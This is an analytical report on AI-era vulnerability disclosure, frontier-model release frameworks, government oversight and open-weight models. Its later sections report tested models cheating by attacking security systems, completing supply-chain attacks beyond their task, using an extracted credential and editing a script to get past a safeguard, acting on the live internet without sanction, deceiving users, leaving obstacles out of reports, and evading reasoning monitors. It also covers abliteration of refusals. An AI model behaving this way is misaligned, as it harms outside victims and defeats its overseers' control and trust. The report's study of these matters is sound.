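OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) promises that a security engineer will review every report before it is sent. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without consent if the vendor doesn't reply or doesn't make a proper effort. This suits a volunteer who needs four months to write a difficult patch. It puts less pressure on a negligent company, which cannot tell whether or when OpenAI will publish without its consent.

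Project Zero has moved furthest towards fixed dates. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over each one. It will publish on the deadline whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw, though it will still track fixes.

In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many reports, and generally to accept their view of how severe a flaw is. If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator.

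The two companies also disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it should not, because attackers are just as likely to find a minor flaw as a serious one. But attackers can do more harm with a serious flaw, which is a reason to fix it sooner. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because Project Zero reports only flaws of substantial severity, whereas Anthropic also reports minor ones.

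### What happened to 23,019 candidate flaws

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to its update on Project Glasswing.

| Flaws counted | Number | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of every severity | 23,019 | The model's scans |
| Candidates the model rated high or critical | 6,202 | The 23,019 candidates |
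| High or critical candidates that people checked | 1,752 | The 6,202 |
| Valid flaws | 1,587 | The 1,752 |
| Valid flaws that reviewers also rated high or critical | 1,094 | The 1,587 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | Checked flaws, plus some that nobody had checked |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 75 | The 530 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. They confirmed 90.6% of the candidates they examined. Reviewers lowered the model's severity rating for 493 of the 1,587 valid flaws, or 31%. If the remaining candidates are like those already checked, about 3,900 of the 6,202 candidates are real flaws of high or critical severity.

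The 530 reported flaws are not a subset of the 1,094. Some maintainers had asked for the model's findings without waiting for a review, and Anthropic had sent out 1,129 unchecked reports of every severity. The 530 include the 175 of these that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic also had 827 confirmed high or critical flaws that it had not yet reported, which brings the total to 1,357. Without the 175, the total is 1,182, still 88 more than 1,094. Those 88 may come from flaws that the model had rated lower than the reviewers did.

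Only 14% of the 530 had a patch. Anthropic pointed out that most of the reports were recent and the 90 days had not yet run out. It also missed some patches, because maintainers do not always announce that an update fixes a security flaw. More seriously, it acknowledged that its reports were slowing patches by adding to the work of people who already had too much.

The latest figures make it harder to blame the low number of patches on the short time maintainers have had. On 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) showed 37,966 candidate flaws of every severity, found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629 flaws.

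On 22 May the same dashboard had shown 1,596 reported flaws (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, 967 of them, or 61%, would still have had no known patch in November, more than five months later. Recent reporting cannot explain that, but some of the 967 may be false alarms or minor bugs that a maintainer reasonably decided to leave, and others may have patches that Anthropic missed.

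Anthropic has a backlog too. By November, the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of them. Somebody else had already reported some of the other 4,147, but Anthropic says that many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. It also sent maintainers 3,225 reports without an outside check, which brought its total to 5,087.

### Why companies patch their own software faster

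Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had an easier task, because they were searching software they could change themselves. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the increase may not be entirely due to the newer model.

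Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. The partners together found 10,000 or more serious flaws, but Anthropic gave no total for how many they had fixed.

Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's own code, used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference from open-source software mainly to the fact that companies can assign their own engineers to fix their code, whereas open-source flaws usually have to be reported privately to a volunteer. In May, several maintainers told Anthropic that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

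High and critical flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest cases. It is also a poor guide to how long patches take when a maintainer receives 20 reports at once and has to deal with them one after another.

People have added to maintainers' load by sending them large numbers of poor reports that a model wrote and nobody checked. The better tools have since improved greatly. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, called the AI reports of early 2025 "appalling". In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), he says Anthropic's reports, including raw output from the model, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. A report with a working exploit helps most, because an engineer can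 confirm the flaw immediately.

Anthropic relied on this improvement when it launched OSS Scanner in October 2026. The service scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up, and sends the maintainers the results without human review. Penetration testers checked 97 high-severity and critical findings from an early version. They accepted 85, found that 11 were real but duplicated other reports, and rejected one. Skipping the review removes the bottleneck at Anthropic but leaves maintainers to check the findings themselves, so the company recommends the service only to teams that already keep up with reports of serious flaws.

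Accurate reports can still be a burden if several people send the same one, because somebody has to read each report before they can recognise it as a duplicate. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, now receives 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023. The average report is also three times as long.

Models can also help with repairs. Anthropic says that many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. Anthropic includes a suggested patch with its own reports where it can. But a maintainer still has to test that a patch fixes the flaw without breaking anything else. TechTarget reports that the Zero Day Initiative shortened its deadlines for some flaws in 2022 because vendors had been releasing patches that did not work. The logging software Log4j needed several updates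 after the first repair of Log4Shell.

### Patches that reveal the flaw

Even a good patch creates a danger for people who have not installed it. When the maintainer of the file server adds a check on the length of file names, anyone who compares the old code with the new can see that the old version lacked it. An attacker can then write an exploit and use it against any server that still runs the old version.

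Building a working exploit from a software patch used to take days of skilled work. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand describes doing it in half an hour with a language model, using a patch for the web framework React. Anand has over a decade of experience, so his result does not show that a novice could have done the same. But a criminal group needs only one person with similar experience to attack thousands of unpatched servers.

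Users often cannot install a patch quickly. If a hospital's file server came as part of a storage device, the hospital has to wait for the device's manufacturer to adopt the patch, test it and send out an update. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. Many organisations could not do this without automatic updates, which can interrupt important systems.

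Project Zero has concluded that keeping the details secret after a patch no longer helps much. Silvanovich proposes assuming that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch is out, though she calls this an imperfect model. She thinks a 30-day wait may even make users less safe, because they may think the flaw is still secret and put off the update. Anthropic will still wait 30 days in most cases. The wait probably gives some protection against attackers who lack Anand's skill, but that protection will shrink as more people get access to models that can do the work for them.

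### Whether 90 days is still right

The 90-day deadline depends on attackers not finding the flaw before the vendor fixes it. If *d* is the chance that an attacker finds it on any given day, and this chance stays the same, the chance that one finds it within *t* days is:

P = 1 − (1 − d)ᵗ

Suppose that the chance of someone else discovering a flaw used to be 0.05% a day. Over 90 days, that adds up to about 4%, a risk that a careful researcher might accept to give the vendor time. If AI makes discovery ten times as likely, the chance rises to about 36% over 90 days, or about 14% over 30 days. These rates are invented, but they show why a waiting period that used to be safe may now be too long.

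Several recent cases suggest that it has become common for people to find the same flaw independently. Anand reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online shop for free, and learned that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks. The Decoder described another case, in which the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days. Others independently published the same class of flaw within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready. Both flaws were probably easier to find than average, since one was in the checkout of a public shop and the other came to light a week after researchers published another serious Linux flaw.

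Attackers sometimes learn of a flaw before a model finds it. In 2025, Big Sleep, an AI agent developed by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, found a flaw in the database software SQLite. According to TechRepublic's *AI Beats Hackers to a Zero-Day Cybersecurity Discovery, Twice*, Google already had signs that hackers were preparing to exploit an unknown flaw, but could not identify it until Big Sleep did. Those hackers could have exploited the flaw during a 90-day wait.

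Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports a rising rate of rediscovery, but doesn't give the rate. The rate would be the most useful evidence for choosing a deadline. Anthropic may be well placed to measure it, because it can see how often different models find the same flaw.

Even if rediscovery is more likely, a shorter deadline makes users safer only if it gets vendors to finish patches sooner. Suppose a vendor needs 60 days to write a patch whatever the deadline is. With a 90-day deadline, and the higher of the invented rates, there is about a 26% chance that an attacker finds the flaw before the patch is ready. With a 30-day deadline, every attacker can read about the flaw on day 30, and users have no patch for another month.

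Vendors have met strict deadlines before. By 2020, they were meeting Project Zero's 90-day deadline for 97.7% of the flaws it reported, according to a post by the team quoted in Security Magazine. But the team was reporting far fewer flaws then. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, fears that overworked maintainers will "burn out and give up" under the new rules (ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*). ITPro also cites the security company VulnCheck's count of 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025.

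The vendors that Project Zero consulted had similar worries. They expected a sudden change to expose users to unfixed flaws. They also thought it might make vendors fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones, or give up on deadlines they could not meet. Project Zero is therefore introducing the 30-day deadline over more than a year. Anthropic is moving to 30 days much sooner, but it allows more exceptions. Its deadlines also don't apply to findings that nobody has reviewed, and 63% of the reports it had sent by November had no outside check.

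Anthropic has also been reluctant to enforce its existing deadline. In June, VulnCheck pointed out that ten flaws had passed the 90-day deadline unpublished and that another 168 would do so within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were overdue and gave the software's maintainers 30 more days. Publishing the flaws on time might have helped attackers more than anyone else. But if vendors come to expect extensions, a 30-day deadline will not make them work much faster than a 90-day one.

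### The US clearinghouse

Several companies may scan the same popular library, check the same flaw and send the maintainer separate reports. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is meant to reduce this duplication. It told the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate scanning, confirm flaws, and prioritize repairs and patches, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

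The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it jointly. An official cited in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) says that government and industry engineers will also work together on fixing the flaws, which could help more than another list. The White House did not name the companies taking part.

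Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that a voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk. A legal duty to patch could force a negligent company to act, but it would help little when the software is maintained by a volunteer who has no time to fix it.

A shared list of unpatched flaws in important software would also be very valuable to anyone who stole it. At the launch, the government had not explained how it would protect the data or which agency would run the clearinghouse from day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought that the government had promised too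 much but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. That alone would be useful, because organisations now have so many patches to install.

### What a developer can publish while flaws remain open

Secrecy about unpatched flaws also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how dangerous a model is. The most convincing evidence that a model can break into well-protected software is a new exploit that works, but publishing one would help attackers.

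OpenAI had tested GPT-6 Astra on known flaws, but was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in its training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During the test, Astra found two more flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an exploit. OpenAI disclosed this on 1 September and said it was still reporting the two flaws to the maintainers. It gave no technical details, so readers had to trust its account of the test's most striking result.

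A developer can safely publish how many flaws its models have found, their scores on tests that use old flaws, and examples of flaws that vendors have already patched. Anthropic, for instance, has described a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker create a convincing fake website for a bank. These examples are always somewhat out of date. By the time users have installed the patches, the developer may have a much more capable model.

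Anthropic also publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding, which is a short string of characters computed from the finding's text. Changing one letter of the text produces a different hash, and nobody can practically work out the text from the hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the company has not changed them. By November the list of hashes had 7,349 entries.

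The hashes make it hard to invent or improve a finding afterwards, but they do not show that a flaw is real or serious. They also do not prove when Anthropic found the flaw, because the date beside each hash comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the date the hash was published.

Developers also have to decide whether to name the affected product. Since 2025, Project Zero has announced the vendor, the product and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw, according to CyberScoop. This warns companies that build on the product to expect a patch. Anthropic keeps the affected product's name secret until the disclosure period ends. This secrecy is now easier to justify, because an attacker with a capable model could learn from the name alone where to start looking.

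## Who decides that the safeguards are good enough

OpenAI had to report the two unknown Chrome flaws that GPT-6 Astra found during testing. The flaws were also evidence about whether the company should release the model at all. No regulator in the United States or the European Union approves AI models before release the way regulators approve medicines, so the developer decides, mostly under rules it wrote itself.

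### From a test to a release

The developer first tests what the model can do and compares the result with a capability threshold. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards its rules require, judges how much risk remains, and decides whether to release the model. If the tests miss an ability that crosses the threshold, the developer treats the model as below it, and nobody has to ask whether stronger safeguards work.

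OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical abilities, cyber abilities, and the ability to speed up AI research. It focuses on severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards while developing it, even if it never plans a release.

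In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new attack strategy against well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

A model that writes superb exploits but cannot plan a campaign would still be Critical under the first condition.

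OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI treats its capability test scores as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools may later draw out more of the same model's capabilities.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reached one of the cyber levels if it could cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. The company could then release the model only if an internal governance body accepted a written argument that it was safe enough. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has formal thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold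 for novel weapons, although it thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's 2025 policy set no formal threshold for hacking ability and only committed the company to keep investigating it.

### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI planned to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

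OpenAI had a second reason for caution. In July, during a cybersecurity test, some of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

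The same post describes a new monitoring system for training and testing. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If an alarm suggests that the model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

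On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. In separate work, experts had directed it at a hardened browser, and it built a series of exploits that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. This evidence fits the first condition better than the second, but the examples that OpenAI described cover only a few systems. OpenAI had to judge whether they amounted to "many", and it took the cautious view that they did.

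OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, after concluding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company accepted that this restriction would prevent some legitimate defensive work.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. But in mid-August it was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some work on Astra was continuing at the time.

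OpenAI can answer that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical in August, and that by 1 September it had set out what the safeguards must do. That reading is defensible, and the delays were expensive. But on that reading, OpenAI chose when to make the designation that would have triggered the halt, and wrote the standard for ending the halt during the same few weeks. Such a rule depends heavily on the good faith of the company applying it.

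### The model's own conduct

Besides misuse by malicious users, OpenAI had to consider harm that Astra might do on its own initiative, and its tests for this were encouraging. It gave models very hard exploit-writing tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In another test, an automated reviewer blocked an action the model attempted, and Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

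AISI's result was much less reassuring. It tested whether models would carry out a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. The simulated victims included open-source maintainers, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The Next Web reports that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, completed such an attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

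So Astra behaved far better than its predecessor in OpenAI's test and far worse in AISI's. Part of the reason may be that AISI's figure counts completed attacks, so a more capable model would score higher even if it were no more willing to attack. OpenAI had also modelled its test on the Hugging Face incident, and training that stops a model from repeating one kind of misconduct may not prevent others. The 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the public version would complete such an attack, because that version has the classifiers and a separate monitor that can stop a task. But Astra's vetted users work with fewer safeguards, in conditions closer to those of AISI's test.

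Socket, a software security company, describes another simulation, in which Astra was flagged for serious misconduct 34 times in 54,218 tasks, or about once every 1,600 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol was flagged 73 times. In one case Astra extracted a password-like credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another it changed a script to get past a safeguard on a live system. Socket concludes that Astra behaved better in the settings tested, but that nobody has shown it will respect its limits everywhere.

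Models have also done this outside simulations. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations because of an incident in a single cyber challenge, which it ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, AISI found, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two. A developer that assesses only whether criminals can misuse its model would miss this risk.

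### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also held back Astra's successor because of how the model behaved. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved in some respects but fell short in doing only what it was authorised to do and in telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than the previous version, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

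This is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a commercially important release, but it is harder to work out what standard the company applied. Soon afterwards it released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, GPT-6.1 Sol tried to get round warnings 23.5% of the time in OpenAI's tests, which was much better than GPT-6 Sol's 64.4% but still worse than Astra's 17.4%. OpenAI may reasonably demand better conduct from a more capable model, since it can do more damage. If so, the standard depends on the model, and outsiders cannot check a release decision from a score alone.

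On 17 November, OpenAI replaced the shelved model with GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, and rated both Critical in cybersecurity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had briefly paused training of its most capable systems in the meantime, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Less than eleven weeks after its first Critical model, OpenAI was offering that level of ability in a model meant for everyday work.

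In OpenAI's test using recent flaws in Chrome, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5%, and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model solved Irregular's 15 hardest challenges, which involved fully protected targets. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the default restrictions in response. OpenAI says this made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cyber work.

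The system card for GPT-6.2 also records that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave obstacles out of reports on their work. This sounds similar to one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. GPT-6.2 Astra may have had a milder version of the fault, or OpenAI may have accepted more of it. Jain's explanation in September gave no scores, so it does not show which is true.

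thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives OpenAI credit for reporting such regressions plainly, but doubts that its extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most. One reason for doubt is that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which weakens the first step of the chain. A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test may not behave as well in ordinary use.

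### Thresholds without numbers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the best systematic study of such rules. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so all of them could have scored much higher by adopting practices from one another's frameworks.

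These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may act more carefully than its documents require. The grading also involved judgement, and several companies have since changed their rules. But the weaknesses Stelling and colleagues describe are easy to recognise in the story of Astra. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

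OpenAI's framework quantifies severe harm but sets no maximum acceptable probability for it. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, and the framework does not establish whether 80% would have been too low or 99% necessary. Aviation regulators expect a manufacturer to show that a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. AI developers could not honestly offer a figure like that because attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them, while a part such as a valve fails at a rate engineers can measure. Developers could still publish targets, before seeing the results, for things they can measure, such as the hours of expert work needed to find a universal jailbreak or the share of attacks that monitoring catches within a day.

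Without such targets, the people who judge the remaining risk have wide discretion, and they work for a company that wants to sell the model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. This does not show that revenue determined OpenAI's judgment. OpenAI gave Astra a rating that brought delays and bad publicity, and it later gave up a flagship release. But the public learns much more easily about cases in which a company restrained itself than about cases in which it found reasons not to apply a threshold.

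### When a rival moves first

Some rules also let a company weaken its safeguards because of what a competitor has done. OpenAI's framework allows this if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release makes the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, which limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It must also announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

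The conditions are sensible, but the last one ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful company able to build such a model. Small increases can also add up. If five developers each loosened their safeguards and raised the total risk by 3%, an increase each might not consider meaningful, the total risk would rise by about 16%.

OpenAI justified Astra's release by the strength of its safeguards, not by this clause. But whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models, and the framework does not require a public announcement when it does. A competitor's carelessness can therefore affect a decision even if no one invokes the clause.

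Anthropic changed its policy more openly. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development of a model if it could not make the model adequately safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their chance to do safety research on the most capable models. It committed instead to publishing regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards.

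Google DeepMind had similarly said in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

The argument is strongest when applied to a long pause by one of several evenly matched companies, which might delay a dangerous capability by only a few months. It is weaker as a reason to release a particular model with poor safeguards, because good safeguards would still stop people who would have misused that model. When several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so under Anthropic's new rule the promise to pause lapses just when the pressure to rush is greatest. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, with Anthropic close behind or ahead, and still released Astra at the start of September, which suggests that a company can pause briefly and stay competitive.

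### What governments can require

Only a few of the checks on these decisions are legally binding. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Main requirement | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| California's frontier AI law | Binding | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Fines |
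| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports | Fines |
| US export controls | Binding when the government applies them | A licence before foreigners get access | Can force a model offline |
| US government testing before release | Voluntary | Early access for official testers | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |

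The EU has the broadest powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. But a developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the Commission will usually use these powers after the model is released.

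Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a framework, including for models they use only internally, and to report critical safety incidents. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is also legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because the law makes a company's promises binding, it gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that promises only "appropriate" measures can almost never be shown to have broken its promise, unlike one that promises to stop 99% of attacks. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws.

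In May, OpenAI (2026) responded to the new laws with a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which matches its practices to the rules of California and the EU. It covers released models, but covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model evades human oversight. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework goes further than the law requires, but the company can change these extra commitments more easily than the ones required by law.

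The US government's role before a release depends mostly on cooperation. President Trump's order of 2 June, which set up the clearinghouse for software flaws, also dealt with the security of advanced models, and Anthropic worked with several departments as they prepared it. Anthropic then promised to give officials early access to any model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. No law required this promise, but Anthropic was under some pressure, since it made the promise on the day the government lifted its controls on Fable 5. Anthropic also called for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, because one developer's promise does not bind the others.

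The suspension of Fable 5 showed that officials can also use export law to stop a model without publishing a standard that it has failed. A developer in the United States can release a model without any approval, but officials can later stop it with an order that the developer could not have predicted.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees for safety. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, so a company could break the accord by dismissing an inconvenient auditor without breaking the law. The auditors could still be the most useful part, because they could check whether a company had followed its own rules before a release. Their usefulness would depend on what they were allowed to see and publish.

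## Models released without these restrictions

Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 after its release because every request went through servers that it or its partners controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. It cannot make anyone run a classifier or keep records of use, and it has no accounts to close. It also cannot recall the model. In early September 2026, the download page for GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month. Many of these were probably repeat downloads. Other people had also made 37 compressed versions of the model. If Z.ai deleted the page, all of these copies would still work.

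Trained refusals come with the weights, but users can remove them. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3 with abliteration, a technique that finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and changes the weights to suppress it. The altered model refused less and kept most of its abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and so may have an interest in this finding, but OpenAI got a similar result with its own model.

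Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, objects that closed models have the same weakness. He cites researchers who undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20, by training it on ten examples through the company's own fine-tuning service. But OpenAI can screen the examples customers submit or shut the service down, and Z.ai can do neither for a model that runs on somebody else's computer.

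A model's size is a modest obstacle to misuse. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter it needs about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Many users therefore rely on hosting companies, which could monitor them. But an attacker can choose a host that doesn't monitor its users, or rent machines to run the model on. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long simulated attack cost $46 with the earlier GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

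Almost everything else a developer can do has to happen before it publishes the weights. It can filter the model's training data, which O'Brien and colleagues found much harder to undo than training it to refuse. It can also test what the model would do with its safeguards removed, and give defenders access before the public release.

### What users gain

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. It can adapt the model to its work, and the developer cannot later change or withdraw it. Gomes adds that few countries have the computing power to train leading models. Smaller open-weight models run on ordinary servers and give other countries one of their few ways to build systems they control.

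When a model's weights are public, researchers can study its internals and test it without the developer's permission. The US testing body CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it could measure the model's hacking ability, refusals and resistance to hijacking. CAISI and AISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 before its weights were public, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a smaller set of tests.

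Defenders can also use these models without permission. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's investigators tried to get help from leading American models, but the models' guardrails blocked them. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. A vetted access programme could also have worked if Hugging Face had already joined one, but even a two-day wait for approval is long during a break-in.

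### OpenAI's search for the worst case

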